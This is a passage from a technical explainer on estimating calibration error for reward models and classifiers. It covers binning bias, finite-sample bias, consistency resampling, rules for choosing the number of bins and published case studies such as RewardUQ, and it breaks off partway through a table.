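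On a symmetrised test set, the left half of the diagram is the right half rotated by 180 degrees around the centre. Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues illustrate reliability curves with an imaginary forecaster whose probabilities tend to be too low. When it predicts 0.5, the event happens about 57% of the time. No symmetrised diagram can look like this, because swapping turns every underestimate into an overestimate. The diagram can show only overconfidence and underconfidence.

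A reliability diagram can improve because the training labels got noisier, as Shen and colleagues show. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preferences, and tested them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. When they flipped 30% of the training labels at random, the ECE fell from 0.183 to 0.086, and the models kept 93% to 95% of their accuracy on UltraFeedback's own evaluation set.

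A model that learned the corrupted labels perfectly would never give any answer a probability above 0.7, because even a unanimous preference would appear reversed 30% of the time. The flips therefore move predictions towards 0.5. Lower calibration error after the flips suggests that the original model was overconfident on RewardBench and that the noise happened to offset this, so it isn't a reason to prefer corrupted data.

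### Error bars

The swapped copies contain no new information, so error bars shouldn't count them as extra data. Testers often compute error bars with the bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, and recomputing the estimate to see how much it varies. For preference data, the tester should draw 1,000 comparisons each time and then add their swapped copies. Drawing 2,000 separate rows would treat each vote as two independent votes.

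In the example, the standard error of the ECE is about 0.015 if the tester draws comparisons. Drawing rows would give about 0.010, which is too small by a factor of √2.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) covers test items that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. If the scores in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation. A comparison and its swapped copy are such a group, because either row determines the other. The software library *evalci* (2026) resamples whole groups. The same approach suits test sets with several comparisons per prompt, where the tester should resample prompts and keep each prompt's comparisons together.

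### A published case: RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* applies the binned estimate to reward models that output uncertainty estimates for their rewards. It uses the vote frequencies in the bins, called "empirical probabilities" in its appendix, in place of the unknown true probabilities.

The researchers compared four methods:

- ENS-MLP trains 20 small neural networks on top of a frozen language model. The average of their rewards is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty.
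- ENS-LoRA uses the spread of eight versions of the language model, each with its own small set of added weights that adjust every layer.
- MCD-DPO fine-tunes a chatbot on the preferences and takes an answer's reward from how much more likely the fine-tuning made it. Repeating the calculation 20 times, with random parts of the model's last internal layer switched off, gives the spread.
- BAY-LIN trains a single linear layer on a frozen language model and estimates how uncertain that layer's weights are.

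The researchers started from either Qwen 3, a family of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork-Reward-V2. The Skywork models are versions of Qwen 3 with up to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The researchers ran ENS-LoRA and MCD-DPO only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need more computing power.

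The researchers chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation. They kept only settings with an ECE below 0.05, then ranked these by a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. This cut-off is a fairly coarse filter, since the standard error in the example with 1,000 comparisons was about 0.015. They also trained each model on two other datasets and reported final results on RewardBench, where each comparison has one benchmark label instead of a vote.

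#### Calibration of the bounds

The uncertainty estimates turn each prediction into a range. For example, the rewards of 2.15 and 1.30 gave a probability of 0.70. If each reward could be off by 0.2 in either direction, their difference is between 0.45 and 1.25, so the probability is between 0.61 and 0.78.

*RewardUQ* extends the binned estimate to these limits. For the upper limit, it sorts rows into bins by their upper bound and counts a gap only where the vote frequency exceeds the average upper bound, U_b:

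upper bound error = Σ (n_b / N) × max(V_b − U_b, 0).

The error for lower bounds counts the cases where the average lower bound exceeds the vote frequency. On a symmetrised test set, the errors for upper and lower bounds are equal, because an upper bound of 0.78 for one answer is a lower bound of 0.22 for the other. *RewardUQ* therefore reports one number, the expected bound calibration error (EBCE).

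Very wide bounds make this error small. A model whose bounds are always 0 and 1 has a bound error of zero, but its bounds give users no information. The ranking score guards against this by counting a prediction as confident only if the two answers' reward ranges don't overlap.

Zero-width bounds also give a useful baseline. The upper bound then equals the prediction, so the error counts only the bins where the prediction is too low. On a symmetrised set with mirrored bins, these bins contribute exactly half of the ECE (in the worked example, 0.020 + 0.012 = 0.032 of the 0.064). A bound error should therefore be compared with half the ECE. For example, a model with an ECE of 0.10 would have a bound error of only 0.05 even if it reported no uncertainty.

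#### Results

On RewardBench, the ECE was typically below 0.10 and the bound error typically below 0.04. The main exception was ENS-MLP on the general 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, where the bound error rose sharply. *RewardUQ* suggests that larger models can overfit in this setup. Its project page leaves out the exception and says that all methods stayed below both limits.

The limit of 0.04 is only slightly below the 0.05 that an ECE of 0.10 would imply without an uncertainty estimate, so by itself it is weak evidence that the bounds are useful. The results for two Qwen 3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) trained on UltraFeedback are more convincing. All four methods had an ECE below 0.1 and a bound error below 0.01. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 0.5, and those further from 0.5 were slightly overconfident.

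These figures are averages of metrics the researchers computed separately for each of RewardBench's four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. This is stricter than pooling all the comparisons because opposite errors in different categories can't cancel, as with the split into factual questions and matters of taste.

*RewardUQ* gives the number of bins only as "M", and neither the project page nor the code's readme gives a value. Since the ECE depends on the number of bins, other researchers can't be sure they can reproduce the ECE of 0.10 or compare their own models with it fairly.

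Using the same number of bins would not by itself make results comparable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an "ECE-10" of 5.18% on RewardBench for its best model, against 26.72% for a baseline. But it measures calibration after grouping the model's scores into tiers for bad, normal and good answers, so its 5.18% and an ECE of 0.05 in *RewardUQ* measure the calibration of different predictions.

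## How binning can understate or overstate the error

An ECE of 0.05 can come from a perfectly calibrated model or from one with a true calibration error of 0.10, because the estimate has two opposing biases. *Binning bias* lowers the estimate when opposite errors cancel inside one bin. *Finite-sample bias* raises it, because the vote frequency in a bin differs by chance from the average preference probability there, and the ECE includes that difference. Collecting more votes for the same bins reduces finite-sample bias but not binning bias.

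### Opposite errors in one bin

Suppose a bin runs from 0.6 to 0.8. For half of its comparisons, the model predicts 0.62 and the vote frequency is 0.72. For the other half, it predicts 0.78 and the vote frequency is 0.68. The average prediction and the vote frequency for the whole bin are both 0.70, so the measured gap is zero. But every prediction in the bin is 0.10 away from the calibration curve, so the true calibration error is 0.10. Splitting the bin at 0.7 would reveal this error, but collecting more votes would not.

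Unlike the model that predicts 0.7 for a mix of 0.9 and 0.5, this model has a calibration error, which only the grouping hides.

Errors cancel only if the model's predictions are too low in one part of a bin and too high in another. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) proves that, with unlimited votes, binning does not reduce the absolute calibration error if the errors within each bin all have the same sign. In the worked example with an ECE of 0.064, the model was overconfident in both confidence ranges, by 0.04 and 0.10. Pooling all 1,000 comparisons into one bin gives an average confidence of 0.724 and an accuracy of 0.66, so the gap is still 0.064. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, binning therefore adds no bias to the absolute error, provided that no bin extends across 0.5.

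Squared error is more sensitive to pooling. In the same example, it falls from 0.0050 with two confidence bins to 0.0041 with one, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight and pooling averages them with small ones. Binning leaves squared error unchanged only if the gap is constant within each bin.

Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy is useful by itself because it requires no choice of bins. In *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification*, Wenger, Kjellström and Triebel (2020) prove that the difference between average confidence and accuracy never exceeds the calibration error. They write this difference in an equivalent form, as the model's average confidence when wrong minus its average doubt when right, each weighted by how often it occurs. A large difference is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but a difference of zero may mean only that overconfidence on some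 comparisons offsets underconfidence on others.

### Why binning can only lower the population error

To isolate binning bias, suppose the tester has unlimited votes, so that chance plays no part. Write g(s) = c(s) − s for the distance of the calibration curve above the diagonal at prediction s. The measured gap in a bin is then the absolute value of the average of g over the comparisons in it. By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of an average is at most the average of the absolute values:

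|E[g(f(X)) | f(X) in the bin]| ≤ E[|g(f(X))| | f(X) in the bin].

Multiply both sides by the share of comparisons in the bin, and add up over all bins. The left side becomes the *binned population error*, which is the ECE that unlimited votes would give. The right side becomes the true calibration error. Therefore

binned population error ≤ true calibration error.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove the same result for squared error and other powers in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. Their proof also shows that splitting bins never lowers the binned population error. Going from 10 to 20 equal-width bins splits each bin in half, but going from 10 to 15 moves some of the boundaries, which could lower the error.

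The inequality does not limit how much error a bin can hide. Kumar and colleagues show that for any set of bins there is a population in which the binned population error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. Suppose a model's predictions are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, all in one bin. All judges prefer the first answer when the prediction is below 0.50 and the second answer when it is above. The bin's vote frequency and average prediction are both 0.5, although each prediction is off by at least 0.49.

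The earlier example with a billion slivers had a similar calibration curve, but the tester had too few votes to detect the jumps. Here there are plenty of votes, and a bin boundary at 0.50 would reveal the whole error. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (Kipnis, 2026) gives a less extreme case for forecasts of continuous quantities, such as temperature. The errors rise and fall in 50 regular waves across the range of outcomes. With 50 equal-width bins, each bin contains one full wave, so the measured error is zero, although the true error is 0.127 on Kipnis's scale.

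Such cases require a calibration curve that changes quickly within a bin. Suppose that the curve's slope, up or down, is never steeper than L. The diagonal has slope 1, so the distance between the two changes by at most 1 + L for each unit of predicted probability. Across an equal-width bin, which has width 1/B, it changes by at most (1 + L)/B, and cancellation cannot hide more than that:

true calibration error − binned population error ≤ (1 + L)/B.

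Futami and Fujisawa (2024) prove this bound for equal-width bins in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. With ten bins and L = 2, the bound is 0.3, which is too large to be very useful.

The bound is considerably tighter if we also assume that a higher prediction never goes with a lower vote frequency. The curve's slope then lies between 0 and 2, so its distance from the diagonal changes by at most 0.1 across a bin of width 0.1. Cancellation can hide an average error of at most half that change, and it hides the most when the two halves of the bin have equal and opposite errors. This happened in the bin with predictions of 0.62 and 0.78, where the distance went from +0.10 to −0.10 and binning hid an error of 0.10. With ten bins, the largest possible binning bias is therefore 0.05 instead of 0.3. Both figures depend on L, which the tester has to assume.

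### How chance adds to the error

Now take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin with n_k votes, each of which is 1 with probability p. The vote frequency has a mean of p and a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1 − p)/n_k). It will be above p in some test sets and below p in others, but the ECE uses the absolute gap, so deviations in both directions add to it. For a normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is sqrt(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. Therefore

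expected gap ≈ sqrt(2p(1 − p) / (π n_k)).

Suppose a tester has 1,000 comparisons with one vote each, all with predictions and preference probabilities close to 0.7, and divides them into bins of equal size:

| Number of bins | Votes per bin | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.037 |
| 40 | 25 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.42 |

Quadrupling the number of bins doubles the expected ECE, and quadrupling the number of votes halves it. The last row needs a separate calculation because the normal approximation fails for a single vote. With one vote per bin, the ECE is the average distance between predictions and votes. That distance is 0.3 if the vote is 1, which happens 70% of the time, and 0.7 if it is 0, so the average is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

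These are confidence bins, so the first row corresponds to 20 mirrored bins on a symmetrised test set. Swapped copies don't count towards the votes per bin.

Finite-sample bias is largest for close preferences, because p(1 − p) peaks at p = 0.5. With 100 votes per bin, the expected gap is 0.040 when the judges split evenly and 0.017 when 95% of them agree. A test set about matters of taste therefore tends to give a higher ECE than one made up of factual questions, even if the model is perfectly calibrated on both.

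The bias can also differ between two models on the same test set. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compare two perfectly calibrated models that resemble Dawid's two weather forecasters. One always predicts 0.5, and the other predicts 0 or 1 and is always right. With a single case in a single bin, the measured error is 0.5 for the first model and 0 for the second. They conclude that it is unjustified to compare two models by their ECEs alone, because the difference may come from the estimator.

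Finite-sample bias matters for the ECE cut-off of 0.05 in *RewardUQ*. If the paper used ten equally filled confidence bins for its 1,000 validation comparisons, a perfectly calibrated model with preference probabilities near 0.6 would have an ECE of 0.039 on average and would exceed 0.05 by chance in about one test set in eight.

#### The bias shrinks as the real error grows

When the real gap in a bin is large, chance raises the measured gap about as often as it lowers it, so the deviations mostly average out. When the real gap is zero, chance can only raise the measured gap. Finite-sample bias is therefore greatest for the best-calibrated models, which makes them harder to tell from worse ones.

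Suppose judges prefer the first answer with probability 0.7 on every comparison. One model predicts 0.70 and another predicts 0.75, so their true calibration errors are 0 and 0.05. With 25 votes per bin, their expected ECEs are 0.073 and 0.084, a difference of 0.011 instead of 0.05. With 100 votes per bin, the expected ECEs are 0.037 and 0.056, so the difference is still less than half its true size.

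For squared error, the expected squared gap in a bin is the real squared gap plus p(1 − p)/n_k, where p is now the average preference probability in that bin. The extra term doesn't depend on the model's error. With B bins of equal size and n votes in total, the bias in the squared ECE is p(1 − p)B/n, or 0.0021 for ten bins in the example with 1,000 votes. Kumar and colleagues also describe each bin as contributing a bias of order 1/n, for a total of order B/n. Because the term is easy to estimate from the votes, corrections usually start from the squared form.

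### Why the ECE is neither a lower nor an upper bound

Futami and Fujisawa put the two biases together. They prove that the expected ECE is at least as large as the binned population error, which is itself at most as large as the true calibration error:

expected ECE ≥ binned population error ≤ true calibration error.

The left inequality holds because the ECE takes the absolute value of the gaps in each test set separately, so chance deviations cannot cancel across test sets. If we averaged the signed gaps over many test sets before taking the absolute value, these deviations would cancel and leave the binned population error. Since the binned population error is a lower bound on both the expected ECE and the true error, the expected ECE can be above or below the true error.

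The bin with predictions of 0.62 and 0.78 can understate or overstate the error, depending on the number of votes. Its true calibration error is 0.10, but its binned population error is 0. The expected gap is about 0.037 with 100 votes, which is too low, and about 0.12 with ten votes, which is too high. With 14 votes it is almost exactly 0.10, but only because the sampling noise happens to equal the error that binning hides.

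Vaicenavicius and colleagues observed the same pattern in a simulation where they could calculate the true error. They drew cases from two overlapping bell curves and had models predict which curve each case came from. Two calibrated models had a true error of zero, and their estimates were small but almost always too high. A third model had a true error of about 0.56, and its estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Underestimates seemed to become more likely as the number of cases per bin increased, as one would expect, because chance then adds less to the estimate while opposite errors within a bin still cancel.

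Both biases depend on the number of bins, so an ECE that rises as bins are added is hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues tested an image classifier, VGG16, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used 5,000 to set bins with equal numbers of images, and measured its error on another 25,000. The square root of the squared error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and rose as they added more. They concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate.

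Some of that rise could be finite-sample bias. With 25,000 images, chance alone could give a perfectly calibrated classifier a measured error of up to 0.012 on this scale with 15 bins, and up to 0.032 with 100 bins. The result is still a good reason to distrust an estimate from 15 bins, but the highest value on such a curve is not a safe lower bound on the true error. A tester would first have to remove the part due to chance.

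### A simulation based on image classifiers

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias under more realistic conditions than those in the examples so far. They started with the outputs of ten image classifiers, covering four network designs and three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). For each classifier, they recorded its confidence in its top choice and whether that choice was correct, which turns the task into a yes-or-no forecast.

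They then fitted two smooth curves to each classifier's results. One describes how often the classifier gives each level of confidence, and the other is its calibration curve. Together the curves determine the true calibration error exactly, so the researchers could draw artificial test sets from them, compute the ECE on each, and compare the average with the true error. They used the square root of the squared error throughout, so their figures are not directly comparable with absolute errors.

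One simulation of perfect calibration used a confidence distribution fitted to a CIFAR-10 classifier but replaced the calibration curve with the diagonal, so the true error was zero. Across a million test sets of 200 cases each, the estimate with the usual 15 equal-width bins was consistently large. A calculation from the fitted distribution gives a typical value of roughly 0.07. Most of this error comes from the lower bins, which hold only a few cases each because the classifier is nearly always very confident. The vote frequencies in those bins are therefore mostly chance.

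The researchers also varied the true error and found that the bias was greatest when the model was perfectly calibrated and generally fell as the true error grew. With 200 cases, an estimate of 0.12 could correspond to a true error of 0.05 or 0.08, depending on how the model's confidence was distributed. Even with 5,000 cases, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could be off by 0.02.

These errors can change which recalibration method a developer chooses. Developers often use the ECE to compare methods such as temperature scaling and histogram binning, which replaces each prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. Roelofs and colleagues examined such choices for the ten classifiers. Choosing by the usual estimate matched the reference choice for three classifiers, while choosing by their own estimator, which sets the number of bins automatically, matched it for seven. If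 there were three methods to choose from, as in an earlier comparison of theirs, picking at random would also match it for about three. Ten classifiers are too few to establish how much better their estimator is, but the result gives little support for choosing a recalibration method by the usual ECE.

How far these results carry over to preference models is uncertain. The classifiers were often almost certain of their answers, and people disagree much less about image labels than about which chatbot answer is better. Reward models often give probabilities closer to 0.5, where each vote is noisier, so a well-filled bin needs more votes to reach the same precision. But their predictions may fill the bins more evenly, which would avoid some of the nearly empty bins that inflated the estimate here. The simulation also used fitted calibration curves that rise steadily, so it could not produce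 the rapid reversals that cause the worst binning bias.

### Comparing the ECE with artificial votes

To measure the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would produce, a tester can replace the real votes with artificial ones drawn from the model's own predictions, like those in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. The model is perfectly calibrated for these votes by construction, so its ECE would be zero without binning bias or chance. Any ECE above zero is therefore finite-sample bias.

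Vaicenavicius and colleagues call the procedure *consistency resampling* and use it to test for perfect calibration. For 1,000 comparisons with one vote each, the steps are:

1. Draw 1,000 comparisons from the test set at random, with replacement, and keep only their predictions.
2. Draw an artificial vote for each comparison from its prediction.
3. Add the swapped copies and compute the ECE with the same binning method as for the real votes.
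4. Repeat the first three steps many times, for example 1,000.
5. Calculate the share of artificial ECEs that are at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value for the hypothesis that the model is perfectly calibrated.

As with the bootstrap, the tester has to add the swapped copies last, or the artificial ECEs will be too small.

In the worked example with four bins, the artificial ECEs would average about 0.015, and 95% of them would be below about 0.03. The real ECE was 0.064. A perfectly calibrated model would produce an ECE that large in fewer than one in 100,000 test sets, so the model is almost certainly miscalibrated. But with 40 equally filled confidence bins, the artificial ECEs would average about 0.067, so an ECE of 0.064 computed with those bins would not be evidence of miscalibration.

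Subtracting the average artificial ECE from the measured one (0.064 − 0.015 = 0.049) overcorrects, because finite-sample bias shrinks as the real error grows. If the real gaps in the example are close to the measured 0.04 and 0.10, chance adds less than 0.001 to the ECE on average, so 0.064 needs almost no correction.

The same artificial votes can be used to add *consistency bars* to a reliability diagram. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced these bars, which show how far each bin's frequency is likely to be from the diagonal if the forecasts are reliable. Vaicenavicius and colleagues draw theirs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of 1,000 artificial data sets. In the worked example, the bar for the bin with an average prediction of 0.88 would run from about 0.85 to 0.91, and the observed frequency of 0.78 is far outside it. For the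 bin at 0.62, the bar would run from about 0.59 to 0.65, and the observed 0.58 is just outside. One bin outside its bar means little when there are many bins, because each bin of a perfectly calibrated model has a 10% chance of falling outside.

A model can look better calibrated than another on a reliability diagram with consistency bars, yet have a higher ECE. Vaicenavicius and colleagues compared a small image classifier, LeNet, with two larger ones, DenseNet and ResNet, on CIFAR-10. The diagrams gave no clear reason to reject perfect calibration for LeNet and were less favourable to the larger networks, but the larger networks could have lower ECEs. This is probably because a weaker classifier is less certain of its answers, so chance adds more to its ECE.

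Ranking models by p-value would not solve this problem. A p-value measures the strength of the evidence against perfect calibration. That strength depends on the number of votes and how noisy they are, as well as on the size of the error. Few trained models are exactly calibrated, so with enough votes the test will reject nearly all of them, including models whose errors are too small to matter. When Vaicenavicius and colleagues trained LeNet to recognise handwritten digits, the test quite consistently rejected the versions with the best log-likelihood, which, like the Brier score, rewards accurate probabilities.

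With few votes, the test instead misses errors that matter. Roelofs and colleagues simulated how often an ECE-based test with a 5% false alarm rate would fail to detect a real error. Detecting an error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500, the test reliably detected only errors above 0.10. Passing the test on a small preference dataset therefore doesn't rule out a substantial error.

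The procedure also assumes that votes are independent given the predictions. Real votes may not be, for example if one judge with unusual tastes votes on 50 comparisons, or if several comparisons share a prompt. Groups of votes then tend to deviate from the predictions in the same direction, so real ECEs vary more than artificial ones and the test rejects perfect calibration too often.

A check against artificial votes cannot detect binning bias. In the bin with predictions of 0.62 and 0.78 and 100 votes, the gap would average about 0.036 with artificial votes and about 0.037 with real ones, so the model would usually pass even though every prediction is off by 0.10. Splitting the bin at 0.7 and repeating the check would raise the average gap to about 0.10 with real votes but only about 0.05 with artificial ones.

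## How the number and placement of bins change the result

The choice of bins can change an ECE considerably, especially on a small test set. Pavlovic calculates an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions by an animal classifier, using five equal-width bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.176 if each bin includes its upper limit and 0.236 if each includes its lower limit. The two ten-bin results differ only because one prediction is exactly 0.70 and moves to the next bin.

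### A rule for the number of bins

More bins reduce binning bias but leave fewer votes in each bin. Futami and Fujisawa combine the two effects in one bound. With equal-width bins and n comparisons with one vote each, the expected distance between the ECE and the true calibration error is at most

(1 + L)/B + sqrt(2B ln 2 / n),

where L is the steepest slope of the calibration curve. The first term limits binning bias and falls as B grows. The second limits the error due to chance and rises with B. The bound is smallest where the two changes balance, so we set its derivative to zero:

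(1 + L)/B² = ½ × sqrt(2 ln 2 / n) × B^(−1/2).

Multiplying both sides by B² and solving for B gives

B^(3/2) = (1 + L) × sqrt(2n / ln 2), or B = (2(1 + L)² n / ln 2)^(1/3).

The best number of bins therefore grows as the cube root of n, so it only doubles when the number of votes grows eightfold. A perfectly calibrated model has L = 1 because its calibration curve is the diagonal, and the formula then gives about 23 bins for 1,000 comparisons and 49 for 10,000.

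At these settings the bound is 0.27 for 1,000 comparisons and 0.12 for 10,000. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 150,000. Reward models often have an ECE below 0.10, so a guarantee of being within 0.27 of the truth is worthless, and the formula is useful only as a guide to how B should grow with the number of comparisons. Even that guide is rough, because for 1,000 comparisons the bound stays between 0.27 and 0.29 for any B from 15 to 40.

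The tester also has to assume a value for L in the formula, because no finite test set can rule out steep jumps in the calibration curve. For 1,000 comparisons, the formula gives 14 bins if L = 0, 36 if L = 3 and 66 if L = 9. In their experiments, Futami and Fujisawa drop the constant and round the cube root of n down, which gives 10 bins for 1,000 cases and 21 for 10,000.

Preference data allow slightly more bins. On a symmetrised test set with B mirrored bins, each comparison falls into one of B/2 confidence bins, so the chance term shrinks to sqrt(B ln 2 / n). For 1,000 comparisons and L = 1, minimising the new sum gives 28 bins instead of 23.

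Other rules give different numbers of bins. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2024) studies a squared estimate that removes most of the chance term, so extra bins add less error. For yes-or-no forecasts with a calibration curve of bounded slope, its analysis has B growing as n^(2/5). *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses Sturges' rule, a histogram formula that rounds log₂ n + 1 up to a whole number. This gives 11 bins for the paper's 1,000 test questions and would give only 15 for 10,000. The paper's conclusions stayed the same under other rules when n was at least 500. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) repeats the conclusion of Nixon and colleagues that no default number is best, because the balance between the two kinds of error differs from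 case to case.

### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Nixon and colleagues drew attention to these choices in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019). According to Roelofs and colleagues, Nixon's group found that the ECE depends on the number of bins, the type of bin and whether the error is absolute or squared, and that equal-mass bins ranked recalibration methods more consistently. Their own measure, the Adaptive Calibration Error, uses flexible bins, but Pavlovic notes that other researchers later found this measure sensitive to binning choices too.

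In the simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-mass bins were consistently less biased than equal-width bins. The advantage was smallest for ImageNet classifiers, whose confidence was least concentrated near 1. The result probably does not carry over to reward models, because it depends on where the predictions lie and on the use of squared error.

For a perfectly calibrated model, each occupied bin adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected squared ECE, however few comparisons it holds. If nearly all predictions are close to 1, several equal-width bins still fall in the middle of the range, where p(1 − p) is large, while nearly all equal-mass bins are close to 1, where it is small. For a reward model whose predictions cluster near 0.5, the equal-mass bins are instead concentrated there, where votes are noisiest.

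The next table shows the size of the effect for 1,000 comparisons, five equal-width confidence bins and a perfectly calibrated model. In this example, 950 predictions have the same confidence and the other 50 are spread evenly over the remaining four bins. The true error is zero, so every value is due to chance.

| Confidence of the 950 predictions | Form of the ECE | Equal-width | Equal-mass |
|---|---|---|---|
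| 0.99 | squared | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 | absolute | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 0.55 | squared | 0.0008 | 0.0012 |
| 0.55 | absolute | 0.016 | 0.028 |

Equal-mass bins are much better in the first row, which resembles the image classifiers, and clearly worse in the last row, which resembles a cautious reward model scored with the usual ECE. They may still be the better choice for such a model if its errors change sign near 0.5, because they are narrowest where most of the comparisons are, so less of the error there cancels out within a bin.

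Futami and Fujisawa's bound for equal-mass bins is looser than the one for equal-width bins. It has extra terms because the boundaries of equal-mass bins depend on the sample, which makes the bins harder to analyse. With L = 1 and 1,000 comparisons, the lowest value of the equal-mass bound is 0.61, at nine bins. Both bounds are worst-case limits, so the looser bound doesn't show that equal-mass bins perform worse.

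### The monotone sweep

Roelofs and colleagues also propose using the votes to set the number of bins. The tester starts with two equal-mass bins and adds one at a time as long as the vote frequency never falls from one bin to the next. When a fall first appears, the tester goes back to the previous number of bins. They reason that answers a model is more confident about should win at least as often as those it is less confident about, so a fall probably means the bins hold too few votes. In support, they cite a result that a model trained by maximum likelihood, as reward models usually are, should have a rising calibration curve when data are unlimited.

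Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026) used the method for all their calibration measurements on 30 open-weight language models in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*.

The sweep works poorly for perfectly calibrated models. Roelofs and colleagues found this when they simulated one with predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, for which the best number of bins was four or fewer. A calibrated model has no binning bias to remove, so each added bin only adds chance error. But its vote frequencies rise steeply, so the sweep keeps adding bins. With 1,000 votes in eight bins, neighbouring frequencies differ by 0.125, about twice the chance variation in that difference, so the sweep would usually reach at least eight bins. The expected ECE with eight bins is about 0.028, compared with 0.010 for a single bin.

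Predictions that cluster near 0.5 have the opposite effect. Suppose a calibrated reward model's confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. With four confidence bins and 1,000 comparisons, the vote frequency should rise by only 0.05 from one bin to the next, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.044. The sweep would often stop at three or four bins, even for a model with errors that only finer bins could reveal.

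Two models can therefore end up with different numbers of bins and different amounts of chance error, which makes them harder to compare. The assumption that the curve rises may also be wrong. Roelofs and colleagues set aside differences between training and test data, but developers often test reward models on prompts unlike those used in training. If a model's most confident predictions on the new prompts really were less reliable than its moderately confident ones, the sweep would treat the drop as noise and choose bins wide enough to hide it.

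### Bins for detecting an error

Some testers only want to know whether a model is miscalibrated. Kipnis shows how the number of bins affects the best possible test. If the deviation still visible after binning has size ε, the strength of the signal relative to chance is about

n ε² / sqrt(2B).

The false alarm rate and the miss rate add up to about 0.32 with a signal of 2 and about 0.05 with a signal of 4. Once the bins are narrow enough to show the deviation, making them narrower only weakens the test, and quadrupling the number of bins halves the signal. Kipnis therefore recommends the narrowest bins that still give the test the desired power.

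In an example with 50 waves of error and a deviation of ε = 0.127, 5,000 cases allow up to 303 bins if the two error rates may total up to 0.1, which is enough to resolve the waves. The limit is proportional to n²ε⁴, where n is the number of cases, so with 1,000 cases it falls to 12 bins, too few to show 50 waves. Halving ε would divide the limit by 16.

Kipnis derives this for forecasts of continuous quantities, but a similar formula holds for votes. Suppose every bin has a gap of ε and votes have a variance of about p(1 − p). The total of the squared gaps, each divided by its chance variance, then rises by nε²/(p(1 − p)) because of the error. Its standard deviation for a calibrated model is sqrt(2B), so the signal is

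n ε² / (p(1 − p) × sqrt(2B)).

With 1,000 comparisons, a vote probability of 0.7 and a calibration gap of 0.05 in every bin, the gap raises the measured mean squared calibration error by about 2.7 times its sampling standard deviation with ten equal-sized confidence bins, but only 1.3 times with 40. Few bins are therefore better for detecting a broad tendency such as overconfidence.

### Stated confidences that cluster on a few values

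In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) measured how much the ECE changes for language models asked to answer questions and rate their certainty from 0 to 100. On 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used only 23 different values, and the three most common made up 83% of its ratings.

The ECE was 0.082 with 10 equal-width bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. It rose by 24% between 10 and 20 bins, though Dai and Wang describe the difference as up to about 13%. Their figure roughly fits their results for a scale from 0 to 20, on which the ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.058.

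Splitting every bin in two can never lower the ECE, so the rise from 10 to 20 bins is no evidence that the larger figure is closer to the truth. If bins include their upper limits, ratings of 95 and 100 share a bin when there are 10 bins but not when there are 20. Because so many ratings take these few values, one boundary can affect a large share of the answers.

Changing the type of bin had a larger effect. With ten bins, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.082 for equal-width bins and 0.051 for equal-mass bins. For Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick, the figures were 0.115 and 0.078. Equal-mass bins are awkward here because GPT-5.2 gave a rating of 95 to about 41% of the questions. Ten equal-mass bins have to split these identical ratings across at least five bins, so the result can depend on how the software orders ties.

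A tester can avoid choosing bin boundaries by giving each stated value its own bin. But GPT-5.2's 20 less common values have only about 170 answers in total, or eight or nine each on average, so their individual frequencies would be very noisy.

The ranking of the scales did not depend on the number of bins, although the ECE values did. For both models, the scale from 0 to 20 had the lowest ECE and the scale from 0 to 100 the highest, whether Dai and Wang used 10, 15 or 20 bins.

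### Odd numbers of bins on preference data

If a symmetrised test set is split into an odd number of mirrored bins, the middle bin always has a calibration gap of zero, because it contains both copies of each comparison in it. The size of the resulting error can be derived from the symmetry. With B equal-width bins, the middle bin runs from 0.5 − 1/(2B) to 0.5 + 1/(2B), which is 0.4 to 0.6 for five bins and about 0.467 to 0.533 for 15.

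Take 20 comparisons. In ten of them, the model gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.55, and the judges pick that answer nine times. In the other ten, it gives 0.90 and the judges agree eight times. With five equal-width bins, the 40 rows fall into three of them:

| Bin | Rows | Average prediction | Votes for first answer | Vote frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
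| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
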